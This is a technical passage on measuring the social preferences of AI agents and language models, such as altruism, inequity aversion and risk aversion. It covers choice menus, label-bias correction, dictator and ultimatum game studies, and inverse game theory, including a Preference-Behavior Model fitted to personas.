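The altruistic agent gives up about 2.5 of its own payoff to raise the other party's from 5 to 8. The inequity-averse agent accepts the same result only if it receives an extra 1.3. If an agent has some altruism and some dislike of being behind, its choices from the menus reveal only the net effect. Under these linear formulas, no menu for two parties can separate the two motives, because every mixture of them ranks outcomes the same way as some pair of α and β.

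### The main instruments

A price list is a series of choices in which one payoff changes from row to row, like the choices between (10, 0) and (k, k). The row where the agent switches narrows one weight to an interval. If the agent switches back and forth, its choices are too noisy to identify a single switching point.

The Equality Equivalence Test, which Kerschbamer published in 2015, uses two price lists like those in the last two columns of the table. Both compare an equal split with an unequal one, which puts the other party ahead in one list and behind in the other. The agent's choices show whether it would give up some of its own payoff to raise or lower the other party's payoff in each position. The test assumes no particular formula for the agent's preferences, so it can also detect spite.

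In an allocation budget, the agent divides tokens between itself and another party at varying exchange rates, as in Andreoni and Miller's experiment. Suppose the agent has ten tokens, each worth 1 to itself or 3 to the other party. An agent that wants equality keeps 7.5 tokens, so both parties get 7.5. One that wants the largest total gives everything away. If each token is instead worth 3 to the agent and 1 to the other party, the agent that wants the largest total keeps everything, just as a selfish agent would. Varying the rate therefore shows how much inequality the agent will accept for a larger total, which is the parameter ρ in the formula Wei and colleagues used for training.

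The slider measure of social value orientation is the quickest of the four. It can give the same angle to an altruist and an agent that minimises inequality, so Murphy and colleagues supplied nine further items to distinguish concern for the total payoff from concern for equality.

### Running the test on a language model

A full test combines many menus, including some the agent is unlikely to have seen in training. The tester varies the wording and the order of the options, and repeats each menu in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Abels and colleagues gave three language models 15 instruments this way. They started a new conversation for each menu or price list, but the model answered all the rows of a price list together, which may make its answers look more consistent than if it had answered each row separately.

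Repeated answers will differ, so the next step is to fit a utility function together with a choice precision. A common assumption is

probability of choosing the first option = 1 / (1 + exp(−precision × utility advantage of the first option))

An agent with β = 0.45 values (10, 0) at 5.5. With a precision of 2, it accepts (5, 5) 27 percent of the time and (6, 6) 73 percent of the time. With a precision of 10, it accepts (5, 5) 1 percent of the time and (6, 6) 99 percent of the time. The preference is the same in both cases, but a single run through the price list would often give the wrong interval for the less precise agent.

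Finally, the fitted function has to predict choices that the tester held back. Abels and colleagues held out one instrument at a time. In a stricter version, they also removed from the fitting data any menu with the same payoffs as a held-out menu, because the function could otherwise predict those choices just by reproducing earlier answers.

A tester can also check the instruments on agents with known preferences. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), models told to care only about fairness, the total payoff or their own payoff mostly chose accordingly between pairs such as (600, 400) and (300, 700). In Abels and colleagues' study, the instruments' estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the weights the models were instructed to use. The match was weaker in some cases. Models told to care only about money had an average estimated weight on money of 0.63 instead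 of 1.

### Estimating from choice probabilities

Language models' choices can also be skewed by how the options are labelled, an error unrelated to payoffs. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a study of risk attitudes, presented twelve models with pairs of identical portfolios labelled A and B. Nine of the models chose one label more than 95 percent of the time, on average.

The study removed the bias toward one label by presenting every menu twice, with the labels swapped the second time. It measured choices in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of answering A divided by the probability of answering B. Suppose a model's preference for a portfolio adds 1 to the log odds of choosing it, and the label A adds 2 to the log odds of choosing whichever option has that label. The log odds of A are then 1 + 2 = 3 when the portfolio is A and 2 − 1 = 1 when it is B. The model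 therefore chooses the portfolio 95 percent of the time in one order and 27 percent in the other, so it seems to reverse its preference. Half the difference between the two log odds, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, gives the preference without the effect of the label.

For the seven open models, the researchers could calculate the odds of each answer without repeating the choices. A language model assigns a score to each possible next piece of text and turns the scores into probabilities. When the answer is a single letter, the score for A minus the score for B is the log odds of A over B. For the five proprietary models, the researchers mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers.

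They then fitted a utility function with one weight for risk:

utility = expected return − b × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

The weight b, which measures risk aversion, varied almost fourfold across models. The fit also gave a scale that works like choice precision. If one portfolio were better by one unit of utility, Gemma 4 would choose it about 81 percent of the time, after correction for labels, and Llama 3.1 8B about 51 percent. The same approach could estimate α and β from pairs of payoffs, although the study did not try this.

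The models never ranked a portfolio with a lower return and higher risk above a better one, and they seldom ranked portfolios in a circle. Their strength of preference was less stable. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both originals should not have changed the odds of choosing one original over the other, but on the study's index, Gemma 4's score corresponds to a change in those odds by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's to a factor of about 1.2.

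Label order can distort measurements of social preferences because a price list measures the point at which the agent is nearly indifferent, and label order has the most influence there. A firm that always put the equal split first could mistake the agent's tendency to answer A for a preference for fairness. The single-letter method also prevents the agent from reasoning before it answers, so a purchasing agent that deliberates might choose differently.

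### Separating generosity from fear of rejection

The inequity aversion formula shows why an agent may offer much more in an ultimatum game than it gives as a dictator. Suppose the sum is 10. As dictator, an inequity-averse agent that gives away g, up to half, has a utility of

(10 − g) − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

If β is below 0.5, each unit given away lowers its utility, so it gives nothing. If β is above 0.5, it gives half.

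Suppose an agent with β = 0.3 is the proposer in an ultimatum game, and expects the other player to accept an offer of 4 for certain and an offer of 2 half the time. Offering 4 is worth 6 − 0.3 × 2 = 5.4 and offering 2 is worth 0.5 × (8 − 0.3 × 6) = 3.1, so the agent prefers to offer 4. It would give nothing as a dictator, so its offer is entirely a response to the risk of rejection.

The comparison works less well for agents that follow a custom. *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* (2015) discusses the roughly 20 percent of people who gave nothing as dictators but offered half in an ultimatum game. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, even a responder with α = 4 accepts any share above 44 percent, so fear of rejection by such a responder would not justify offering half. Those who offered half may have expected responders to insist on an equal split, or thought of it as the normal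 offer.

Measuring β from ultimatum offers alone counts caution about rejection as fairness. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) measured it from models' average offers, and *LLM economicus?* (2024) also fitted its "guilt" weight to choices in ultimatum games. The responder's choices are better evidence about α because the responder moves last. An agent whose lowest acceptable share is m has α = m/(1 − 2m), so a minimum of 25 percent implies an α of 0.5.

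*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models in the dictator and ultimatum games. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave more than people did as dictators, but only Qwen also offered more than people did as an ultimatum proposer. Fear of rejection therefore probably explains less of the GPT and DeepSeek models' offers than it does of people's. All the models except DeepSeek would accept lower offers than people would, which suggests a weaker dislike of getting less than the other player.

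### How language models divide money

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, collected about 120 dictator-game offers from each of ten open models, varying the sums and prompts. They first checked whether the models understood payoffs, using a game in which the model divides money into two shares and the other player chooses which to take. Both a selfish player and a fair one should split the money evenly in this game, and the models did so or came close.

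In the dictator game, most models still offered close to half in at least some prompts, while Gemma 3 always offered nothing. Cook and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to nine of the models, excluding Gemma 3 because its answers never varied. In the notation used here, β was between about 1.5 and 3.7 for every fitted model except Llama 4 Maverick, where it was 0.17. They cite human averages of about 0.4 to 0.5 for each weight and conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

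The evidence for the size of these weights is weak. A β above 1 means that an agent would throw away money to reduce its lead, but an agent dividing a fixed sum never has that option. As the formula for dictator giving shows, any β above 0.5 makes an even split the best choice. The rest of the estimate depends on how tightly the offers cluster around half, and strong preferences with noisy choices can produce the same pattern as weaker preferences with less noise. For Mistral v0.3, the fitted values are roughly β = 1.8, α = 1.7 and a noise level of 0.34. Under Cook and colleagues' equations, β = 0.89, α = 0.14 and a noise level of 0.1 predict exactly the same offers. The data for this model therefore support only the conclusion that β is above 0.5.

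Offers of half may not come from inequity aversion. Abels and colleagues, whose instruments covered a wider range of payoffs, found that versions of Gemma, Qwen and Muse gave about equal weight to their own and the other party's payoff and almost none to the gap between them. However, these weights poorly predicted how the same models played games. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) found that models' choices about dividing resources did not match human preferences, and other researchers cite the study as evidence that models rarely minimise inequality.

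Some models may also have misread the game. In Cook and colleagues' version, the other player can reject the offer, but the dictator then keeps everything, so the dictator has no reason to fear rejection. Phi 4 defended giving 40 percent by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". A model's explanation doesn't prove what caused its choice, but this one would make sense only in an ultimatum game.

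Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in the ultimatum game, with sums from $10 to $10,000. They asked for 50 answers in each condition, each in a new conversation. The table shows average offers and average minimum acceptable shares.

| Model | Share offered | Lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
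| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

GPT-5 mini came closest to what game theory predicts for a selfish player. Two of the smallest models offered more than half on average. Neither inequity aversion nor a reasonable fear of rejection explains offers that large. In many of their explanations, the models described a large offer as the safest way to avoid getting nothing. In one, Mistral 7B advised keeping $1 of $10.

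Both studies tested Gemma 3, which gave nothing as a dictator but offered 23 percent on average as a proposer. This fits caution better than generosity, but the comparison is only suggestive because the prompts differed between the studies. Araujo and Uhlig did not include a dictator game, so the other models' offers can't show how generous those models are.

A model may offer less than it would accept. When advising a person on what to offer another AI, the DeepSeek model recommended about 10 percent. When acting as an AI responding to a person's offer, it set a minimum of about 13 to 27 percent, depending on the sum. A firm that used this model to make offers to another copy of the model could therefore expect the copy to reject every offer.

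### Wording, roles and reasoning

Cook and colleagues described the dictator game in three ways. The model either advised the player who divided the money, took that player's role in a game described in the third person, or received the question directly as "you". These are the estimated offers, as percentages of the sum:

| Model | Advises the player | Takes the player's role | Addressed as "you" |
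|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 51 | 29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 45 | 46 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 45 | 54 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 44 | 36 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 47 | 34 |

For Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout, changing the role shifted the offer between nearly selfish and equal, while asking for an explanation had little effect. The two versions of Phi 4 with extra training in reasoning gave much less than the original when advising, but about as much when they took the player's role. Reasoning doesn't always reduce the weight models put on fairness. In *Outraged AI* (2025), the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 punished unfair divisions more often than people did, and so did two models without extended reasoning. All four punished much more often when the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, but hardly more as it became more unequal. A linear weight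 fitted to large gaps would therefore understate how strongly they react to small ones.

In the ultimatum game, Llama 3.3 70B offered a share about 72 points smaller when it advised a person than when it played for itself. Gemma 3's estimated offer to another AI fell from 50 percent when the sum was $10 to 5 percent when it was $10,000, although Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives the same division for any sum if the responder's demands stay proportional to it. Cook and colleagues also report that presenting the division as a currency exchange made models more selfish. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, question whether earlier dictator-game results are robust, because many studies ignored the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour.

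Some of these changes are compatible with calling the results preferences. An agent can consistently value a payment to a person more than a payment to an AI, which has no obvious use for money. When Llama 3.3 played for itself, it offered nearly everything, perhaps only because it put little value on its own share. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't represent such a low value because it fixes the weight on the agent's own payoff at 1. The menus should therefore put the agent in the role it will have at work and state that the first payoff goes to Firm A.

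Changing the order of the labels is different, because the outcomes stay the same. If an agent's ranking stays the same under such changes and the fitted function predicts its choices from new menus, it is reasonable to say the agent has a preference, at least for that model with those instructions. If the ranking depends on the order, the result reflects the questionnaire more than the agent. By this standard, the risk study found fairly stable rankings but unstable strengths of preference. The studies of social preferences have mostly measured how offers change with role and sum, and have done less to check whether rankings hold when the presentation changes but the outcomes don't. Most of the models in those studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so Firm A can use the same methods but should expect different numbers.

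### Learning a chooser's motives by watching

Firm B may never get to test A's agent, but it could see some of the agent's choices. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied how people learn about one another from such choices. Participants repeatedly chose between two pairs of payoffs or predicted what a particular partner would choose, and saw the actual choice after each prediction. All payoffs were random whole numbers from 1 to 5, which allows 625 menus. This variety matters because in an ordinary dictator game with a fixed sum, giving to a poorer partner always reduces the gap, so altruism and dislike of inequality are hard to tell apart.

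In Stanley and colleagues' model, an observer starts with a probability distribution over the chooser's possible weights. After each choice, the observer multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that an agent with those weights would have made that choice, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose B's managers think that A's agent is equally likely to be altruistic (λ = 0.45) or inequity-averse (α = 0.8, β = 0.45), with a choice precision of 1 for both types. They first see it choose (6, 6) over (10, 0). Both types would do this 62 percent of the time, so the managers learn nothing about which type it is, and repeating the choice would not help. They then see it choose (5, 8) over (5, 5). An altruistic agent would do this 79 percent of the time and an inequity-averse one 8 percent, so the probability that the agent is altruistic rises from 50 to about 90 percent.

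This model predicted participants' guesses better than alternatives without Bayesian updating. It also outperformed more than 15,000 models that sorted choosers into a few fixed types, so participants seem to have treated motives as matters of degree. Participants made choices too, which let the researchers compare what people expected of others with what they preferred themselves. Most gave some weight to a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much to their own. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of Fehr and Schmidt's assumption about α and β, but at first they expected others to dislike being behind more. If B's managers began with the same expectation about an agent that resembled these people, they would overestimate how readily it would give up profit to stop B from getting ahead.

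## Estimating preferences from play in games

A menu of payoffs leaves out much of what A's agent will face in the forest, where the result of its order depends on what B's agent orders and how B's agent responds next season. A's agent might also weigh B's payoff differently once B's side can act. Inverse-game estimation infers the preferences that best explain the moves in a game. Firm A can use it on test games it designs, and B's managers can use it on the orders they have already seen, which may be all the evidence they ever get about A's agent.

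### Working backward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the training described earlier by inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why the reward is more useful than a copy of the behaviour. A copy predicts what the agent will do under the same conditions, while the reward also predicts what it will do after conditions change, such as when the price of oak doubles.

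Inverse game theory extends this idea to agents whose best moves depend on one another. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) assume that the observed play is a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint moves, possibly coordinated by an outside signal, in which no player would gain by departing alone. Each possible departure gives one inequality that the player's utilities must satisfy, and the result is the set of all utilities that satisfy these inequalities.

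Suppose that both agents always cooperate in the one-season oak game. A's agent has nothing to gain by defecting, so its β is at least 0.4, the threshold found earlier. Suppose also that in some other seasons, exploiting a cooperator would earn A 9 instead of the 5 it would earn in the oak game, and A's agent defects while B's cooperates. Then 9 − 9β ≥ 3, so β is at most 0.67. Kuleshov and Schrijvers combine constraints from different games in the same way. If both agents had always defected, the observer would have learned nothing about β, because A's agent would never have passed up a chance to get ahead.

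The calculation is manageable when a few numbers describe the utilities. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) writes each player's utility as a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, and the observer estimates the weights. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the features are the agent's own payoff, how far it is behind others and how far it is ahead of them. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show that finding utilities that fit an equilibrium can be easy even in games where computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable, provided the observer knows the game's structure. If the observer must also work out who affects whom, finding the utilities is generally intractable.

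Usually many utilities fit the observed play. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes could be in equilibrium whatever it did, so the observer has to rule out indifference by assumption. A later method, also called *Inverse Game Theory*, selects the "incenter", which is roughly the middle of the set of remaining candidates. In the oak example, the incenter would be a β of about 0.53.

Exact equilibrium is too strict a standard for an agent that makes mistakes. Suppose A's agent cooperates in 95 of 100 identical seasons with a partner that always cooperates. If every choice was optimal, the 95 cooperative seasons imply that β is at least 0.4 and the other five imply that it is at most 0.4, so the agent must be exactly indifferent. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) reports that a common family of methods is highly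 sensitive to noisy or inconsistent play. Its alternative estimates the utilities under which the players gave up the least by not deviating. In a simulated market where firms choose quantities, this method stayed accurate with noisy data, while the older methods gave degenerate estimates.

An observer can also model the noise by assuming a choice precision, and the noise can then help in estimating preferences. Two agents with β = 0.45 and β = 0.9 would both always cooperate with a cooperator if they never made mistakes, so their moves would be identical. With a precision of 1, they cooperate 56 and 92 percent of the time, and the frequencies show which one cares more about the gap. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves that in games where one player commits to a strategy and another responds, the second player's utility is easier to learn if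 that player responds noisily than if it always picks the best reply.

### Two cooperative orders

The probabilistic version of the method assumes a utility function with unknown weights, a set of beliefs the agent holds about its partner, and a noisy choice rule. Together, these assumptions give the probability of each move for any set of weights. The observer then gives more credence to weights under which the observed moves were more likely, as B's managers did earlier when they watched A's agent choose from menus.

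Suppose that B's managers think A's agent is equally likely to be selfish or to have β = 0.6. They assume a choice precision of 1, and they know that A's agent is sure of B's cooperation. In a single season, the selfish agent values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5, so it cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + exp(5 − 3)) = 0.12

The agent with β = 0.6 values defecting at 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2, so it cooperates with probability

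1 / (1 + exp(2 − 3)) = 0.73

A cooperative order is about 6.1 times as likely from the second agent as from the first, so each one multiplies the odds that the agent has β = 0.6 by that ratio. If the managers see two such orders in separate one-season games, the odds rise from even to about 38 to 1.

Now suppose that the seasons continue, the agent's discount factor is 0.8, and B's agent cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. For the selfish agent, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 and defection is worth 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9. For the agent with β = 0.6, the values are 15 and 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. These figures assume that each agent expects to make the best choices from then on. The selfish agent cooperates with a probability of 99.8 percent and the other with 99.99 percent. Two cooperative orders now move the odds from even to only 1.005 to 1, and a hundred in a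 row to about 1.3 to 1, because the selfish agent's interest in future orders makes it cooperate almost as often as the other.

A defection would still be informative, because the selfish agent is 20 times as likely to defect. But it would defect by mistake only about once in 400 seasons.

The answer also depends on getting the agent's beliefs right. Suppose A's agent is fair, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, but thinks B's agent is as likely to defect as to cooperate. It then values cooperating at −0.5 and defecting at 1.5, so it cooperates 12 percent of the time, exactly as often as a selfish agent that is sure its partner will cooperate. Managers who wrongly assumed that A's agent was sure B's agent would cooperate would take two defections as evidence, at odds of about 11 to 1, that A's agent was selfish.

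### When different preferences fit the same moves

More data from the same game may not help. With a cooperative partner, the agent's choices in the one-season oak game depend only on its utility advantage, 5β − 2, multiplied by its precision. The three agents below cooperate equally often, so we could not tell them apart even with data from a million seasons. They cooperate at different rates when the payoff from exploitation is 9.

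| Agent | Cooperates when exploitation pays 5 | Cooperates when exploitation pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.8, precision 0.5 | 73% | 65% |
| β = 0.6, precision 1 | 73% | 35% |
| β = 0.5, precision 2 | 73% | 5% |

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this kind of ambiguity, which comes from too few experiments, from ambiguity about the choice of units, which is harmless and which no experiment can resolve. They prove that if the agent always behaves optimally, an observer who can freely choose the environments can eliminate the first kind with a small number of experiments.

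Repeated games add a further ambiguity, because the observer can't tell how much the agent chooses a move for its immediate reward and how much for what follows. The oak game with permanent retaliation has four unknown rewards by Cao and colleagues' count, one for each of two moves in two situations (B's agent is still cooperating or is retaliating). The data give only one cooperation rate for each situation, which leaves two quantities free. Whatever values the observer assigns to being in the two situations, some set of rewards reproduces the behaviour exactly. Cao and colleagues show that observing the agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the rewards up to a constant. They assume that the observer knows how noisy the agent's choices are and that the agent plans correctly.

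Without assumptions about how an agent plans, watching it play a variety of games isn't enough to infer its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions, errors included. They show that any reward can explain any behaviour if the planner is chosen to fit. For example, an agent that defects whenever that earns it more money may want money and plan well. It may instead want to lose money but always choose the action that least serves that goal, or it may want nothing and act this way out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every game.

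Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't find the right explanation by choosing the simplest one, because the habit explanation is among the simplest available, and the one with the reversed reward is about as simple as the sensible one. The observer has to add an assumption that can't be inferred from the behaviour. One such assumption is that choice precision is positive, meaning that the agent tends to choose what it prefers. This rules out the agent that always picks the worst option, but it doesn't determine how much of a surprising move to attribute to error.

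### The Preference-Behavior Model

In October 2026, Abels and colleagues applied inverse-game estimation to language models in what they call the Preference-Behavior Model. It estimates an agent's preferences together with several ways in which its choices might depart from them. Let X be the agent's total payoff over a game, Y its partner's, and E an environmental outcome that the game reports separately and never adds to anyone's earnings. The utility function is

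U = { m·[(1 − λ)·X + λ·Y] − q·|X − Y| + v·E } / 10

with m + |q| + v = 1. Here λ is the altruism weight, between 0 and 1, and m is the weight on payoffs in general. A positive q means that the agent dislikes inequality, and a negative q means that it likes it. The weight v applies to the environment. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens a player gets each round, only sets the unit. The weights have to add up to 1 because an agent with twice the weights and half the precision would make the same choices.

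The ratio v/m is the number of tokens of payoff that one unit of environmental benefit is worth to the agent. Similarly, q/m is the number of tokens that removing one token of inequality is worth to it. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, the formula implies α = q/m − λ and β = q/m + λ. Since λ can't be negative, α can't be larger than β. Fehr and Schmidt assume the reverse about people. The model therefore can't represent the fair agent with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, whose λ would have to be −0.1. The fit could only approximate that agent's preferences or leave the difference as error.

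Five behavioural parameters govern how preferences become choices:

- Choice precision has the same meaning as before.
- The discount factor reduces the weight of later rounds in every decision.
- The planning parameter ω is the probability that the agent considers only the current round.
- The repetition bias makes the agent more likely to repeat its previous action, or less likely if the bias is negative.
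- The lapse rate ε is the probability that it picks an action completely at random.

For each action, Abels and colleagues calculate one value from the whole remaining game and another from the current round alone. Precision and repetition bias turn each set of values into choice probabilities, p(full) and p(one). The probability of an action is then

(1 − ε)·[(1 − ω)·p(full) + ω·p(one)] + ε / (number of actions)

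Suppose full planning gives an action a probability of 0.9 and short-sighted planning gives it 0.3. With ω = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and eleven actions, the agent chooses it with probability 0.71. A low contribution could come from a low λ, from considering only the current round or from giving little weight to later rounds, so the method estimates all the parameters at once. Its priors favour patient, consistent agents with full foresight, so it attributes moves to error only as far as the data support this.

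#### Three games

The language model played one to five rounds with a scripted partner. In each round, both received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each token contributed returns between 0.525 and 0.975 tokens to the contributor and an amount in the same range to the partner.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, the number is also a contribution. If the two contributions fall short of a threshold, each player may lose some or all of the tokens it kept, with a probability between 10 and 90 percent.
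- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number is the effort put into harvesting a shared stock. More total effort lowers the return on each unit, and the stock collapses if the players take too much.

The payoffs varied so that agents with different motives would choose different moves. If a contributed token returns 0.6 to the agent and 0.8 to the partner, the agent loses 0.4 by contributing, so an agent that cares only about its own and its partner's payoffs contributes if λ is above 1/3. If the returns are 0.9 and 0.6, it contributes if λ is above 1/7. In some public goods games, contributions harmed the environment, so an agent that cared about its partner and one that cared about the environment would choose differently. In the collective-risk dilemma, a selfish agent gains from closing a gap of d tokens only if d is less than 10 × the probability of loss × the share lost. If it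 faces a 30 percent chance of losing half its tokens, it should contribute at most one token, so self-interest would not explain a larger contribution.

Abels and colleagues drew 500 such scenarios for each game. They ran 100 of them ten times each, to measure how much the choices varied, and the other 400 once. The partner might always choose the same number, copy the language model's last move, or punish a low contribution for one round and then forgive. They told the model which rule its partner followed and used the same rule in the estimation.

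The agents were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played both without special instructions and with each of 24 personas, which were short descriptions of what to care about. One persona cared only about its own payoff, another only about the environment, and another wanted the largest possible gap between the players. One was indifferent to everything, so it had no target weights. The design called for about 315,000 games in total.

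### Choices from menus and choices in play

Without a persona, the three models had an estimated λ close to zero in every game, although they had shown equal regard for both parties in the menus (a λ of about 0.5). The environmental weight was high in the menus and much lower in play, while the inequality weight was close to zero in both.

A firm that used only menus to estimate an agent's preferences could expect the agent to always cooperate in the one-season oak game when it would in fact always defect.

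The games involve planning and the menus do not, so short-sightedness might have explained the difference. To test this, Abels and colleagues used the weights from the menus to predict the models' choices in the final round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for. The models still earned more than predicted in all three games. The gap was clearest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of their tokens and their partners earned little.

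In the other two games, the partners did fairly well. This is compatible with a λ near zero, because a selfish player may also want to prevent a shared loss or keep harvesting effort down. The estimation needs a model of each game because counting cooperative moves alone would have made these agents seem much kinder in some games than in others.

The experiment doesn't show why the menus and the games gave different results. The models may respond to the presence of another active player, the description of the decision, or the number of considerations involved. Each game was described in only one way, and different wording might have narrowed or widened the gap.

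### Recovering instructed preferences

The researchers could check the estimates against the personas, which specified what each agent was supposed to care about. The estimated weights correlated with the instructed ones at 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma, compared with 0.83 in the menus. Across the three games, the correlations were 0.92 for Gemma, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.85 for Muse.

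A high correlation means that the estimates rise and fall with the instructed weights, but the estimated values can still be wrong. The table compares some instructed weights with the average estimates.

| Weight | Instructed | Estimated from games | Estimated from menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism (λ) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism (λ) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Payoffs (m) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Payoffs (m) | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
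| Payoffs (m) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Inequality (q) | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Environment (v) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Extreme instructions are easy to recognise from play, but moderate ones can be hard to tell apart. On average, agents meant to give payoffs a third of the weight looked almost the same as agents meant to give them half. The personas described priorities in words, not numbers, so part of the similarity may come from how the models interpreted them.

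The persona that cared only about the environment gave the most uneven results. Its environmental weight should have been 1. The estimate was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.95 in the menus, but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. The models may not have applied the instruction well when harvesting affected the stock over time. The choices in this game may also separate the motives poorly, or the assumed utility function and planning model may fit the game badly. A deployer who tested this persona in only one game could have judged it very differently depending on which one they used.

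To find out whether such departures were more than estimation error, Abels and colleagues fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest. The estimated preferences predicted better than the instructed ones, even when the behavioural parameters were free to adjust to the instructed preferences. The agents therefore seem to have departed systematically from their instructions. Predictions were also worse when preferences were fitted with the behavioural parameters fixed to assume that the agents planned perfectly and almost never erred.

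### Predicting one game from another

A deployer usually wants to know how an agent will act in a game it hasn't played. Abels and colleagues used the preferences and behavioural parameters from one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. For comparison, they predicted choices from the agent's instructions, assuming it followed them perfectly.

In most cases, the model estimated from another game predicted the chosen action at least as often as the instructions did, and it did better in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. It did slightly worse for Qwen when predicting the common-pool dilemma, and for Muse when predicting the public goods game from the common-pool dilemma. The collective-risk dilemma gave the best predictions for the other two games, perhaps because it involves a costly contribution, as in the public goods game, and a possible loss for both players, as in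 the common-pool dilemma.

Preference estimates were also consistent across games. Estimates from one game generally correlated with those from another about as strongly as with the instructions, and sometimes more strongly. Estimates from menus usually predicted them less well, particularly for the weights on payoffs and the environment. B's managers will never see the instructions that A gave its agent, but watching the agent play a different game might be nearly as good as seeing them.

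This result calls for caution for three reasons. The comparison agent almost never errs, so it assigns a tiny probability to any unexpected move and does badly on measures that penalise overconfidence. The transferred model also includes the agent's error rates, so its success doesn't show that preferences alone carry over. The transfer scores come from agents with personas, whose explicit instructions may have made them more consistent than an ordinary purchasing agent.

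The games were also easier to interpret than the forest. All the partners followed fixed rules that the agent knew, and no game lasted more than five rounds. A's agent will have to form its own expectations about B's agent, which may be adapting to it. If the observer misjudges those expectations, its estimate of the preferences will be wrong too, as happened when the managers mistook a doubtful partner for a selfish one. Abels and colleagues used one wording for each game and each persona. They also note that estimating preferences and errors jointly doesn't establish a unique way to separate them.

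### Choosing games that tell motives apart

A deployer designing its own tests can learn more by eliciting different moves than by collecting more of the same ones. The table shows how often three agents would cooperate in the oak game with a choice precision of 1. The fair agent has α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, and the altruistic agent has λ = 0.6.

| Situation | Selfish | Fair | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
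| One season, partner sure to cooperate | 12% | 73% | 73% |
| One season, partner equally likely to do either | 18% | 12% | 82% |
| One season, partner sure to defect | 27% | 0.7% | 88% |
| Endless seasons, discount factor 0.8, permanent retaliation | 99.8% | 99.99% | 73% |

Changing the partner separates altruism from inequity aversion. The altruistic and inequity-averse agents treat a cooperator alike, but in a single order to a known defector, the altruistic agent is about 130 times as likely to cooperate. Telling the agent what its partner will do also helps, because doubt can make a fair agent cooperate less often than a selfish one, as in the second row.

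In the last row, the altruistic agent is the least reliable cooperator of the three in the long game. Retaliation doesn't deter it from defecting, because it values being exploited as highly as mutual cooperation. Steady cooperation in that game is therefore evidence against altruism.

Changing the horizon separates preferences from planning. Suppose a contract lasts two seasons and the partner will answer a defection in the first with a defection in the second. A selfish agent that plans ahead cooperates 88 percent of the time in the first season and, if it has cooperated, 12 percent of the time in the second. A selfish agent that considers only the current season cooperates 12 percent of the time in both. With β = 0.6, an agent that plans ahead cooperates 95 percent of the time in the first season and 73 percent in the second, while an agent that considers only the current season cooperates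 73 percent of the time in both. We can therefore infer an agent's preference from how often it cooperates in the last season, and its planning from how much its cooperation drops between the first season and the last. The test works only if the agent knows which season is the last.

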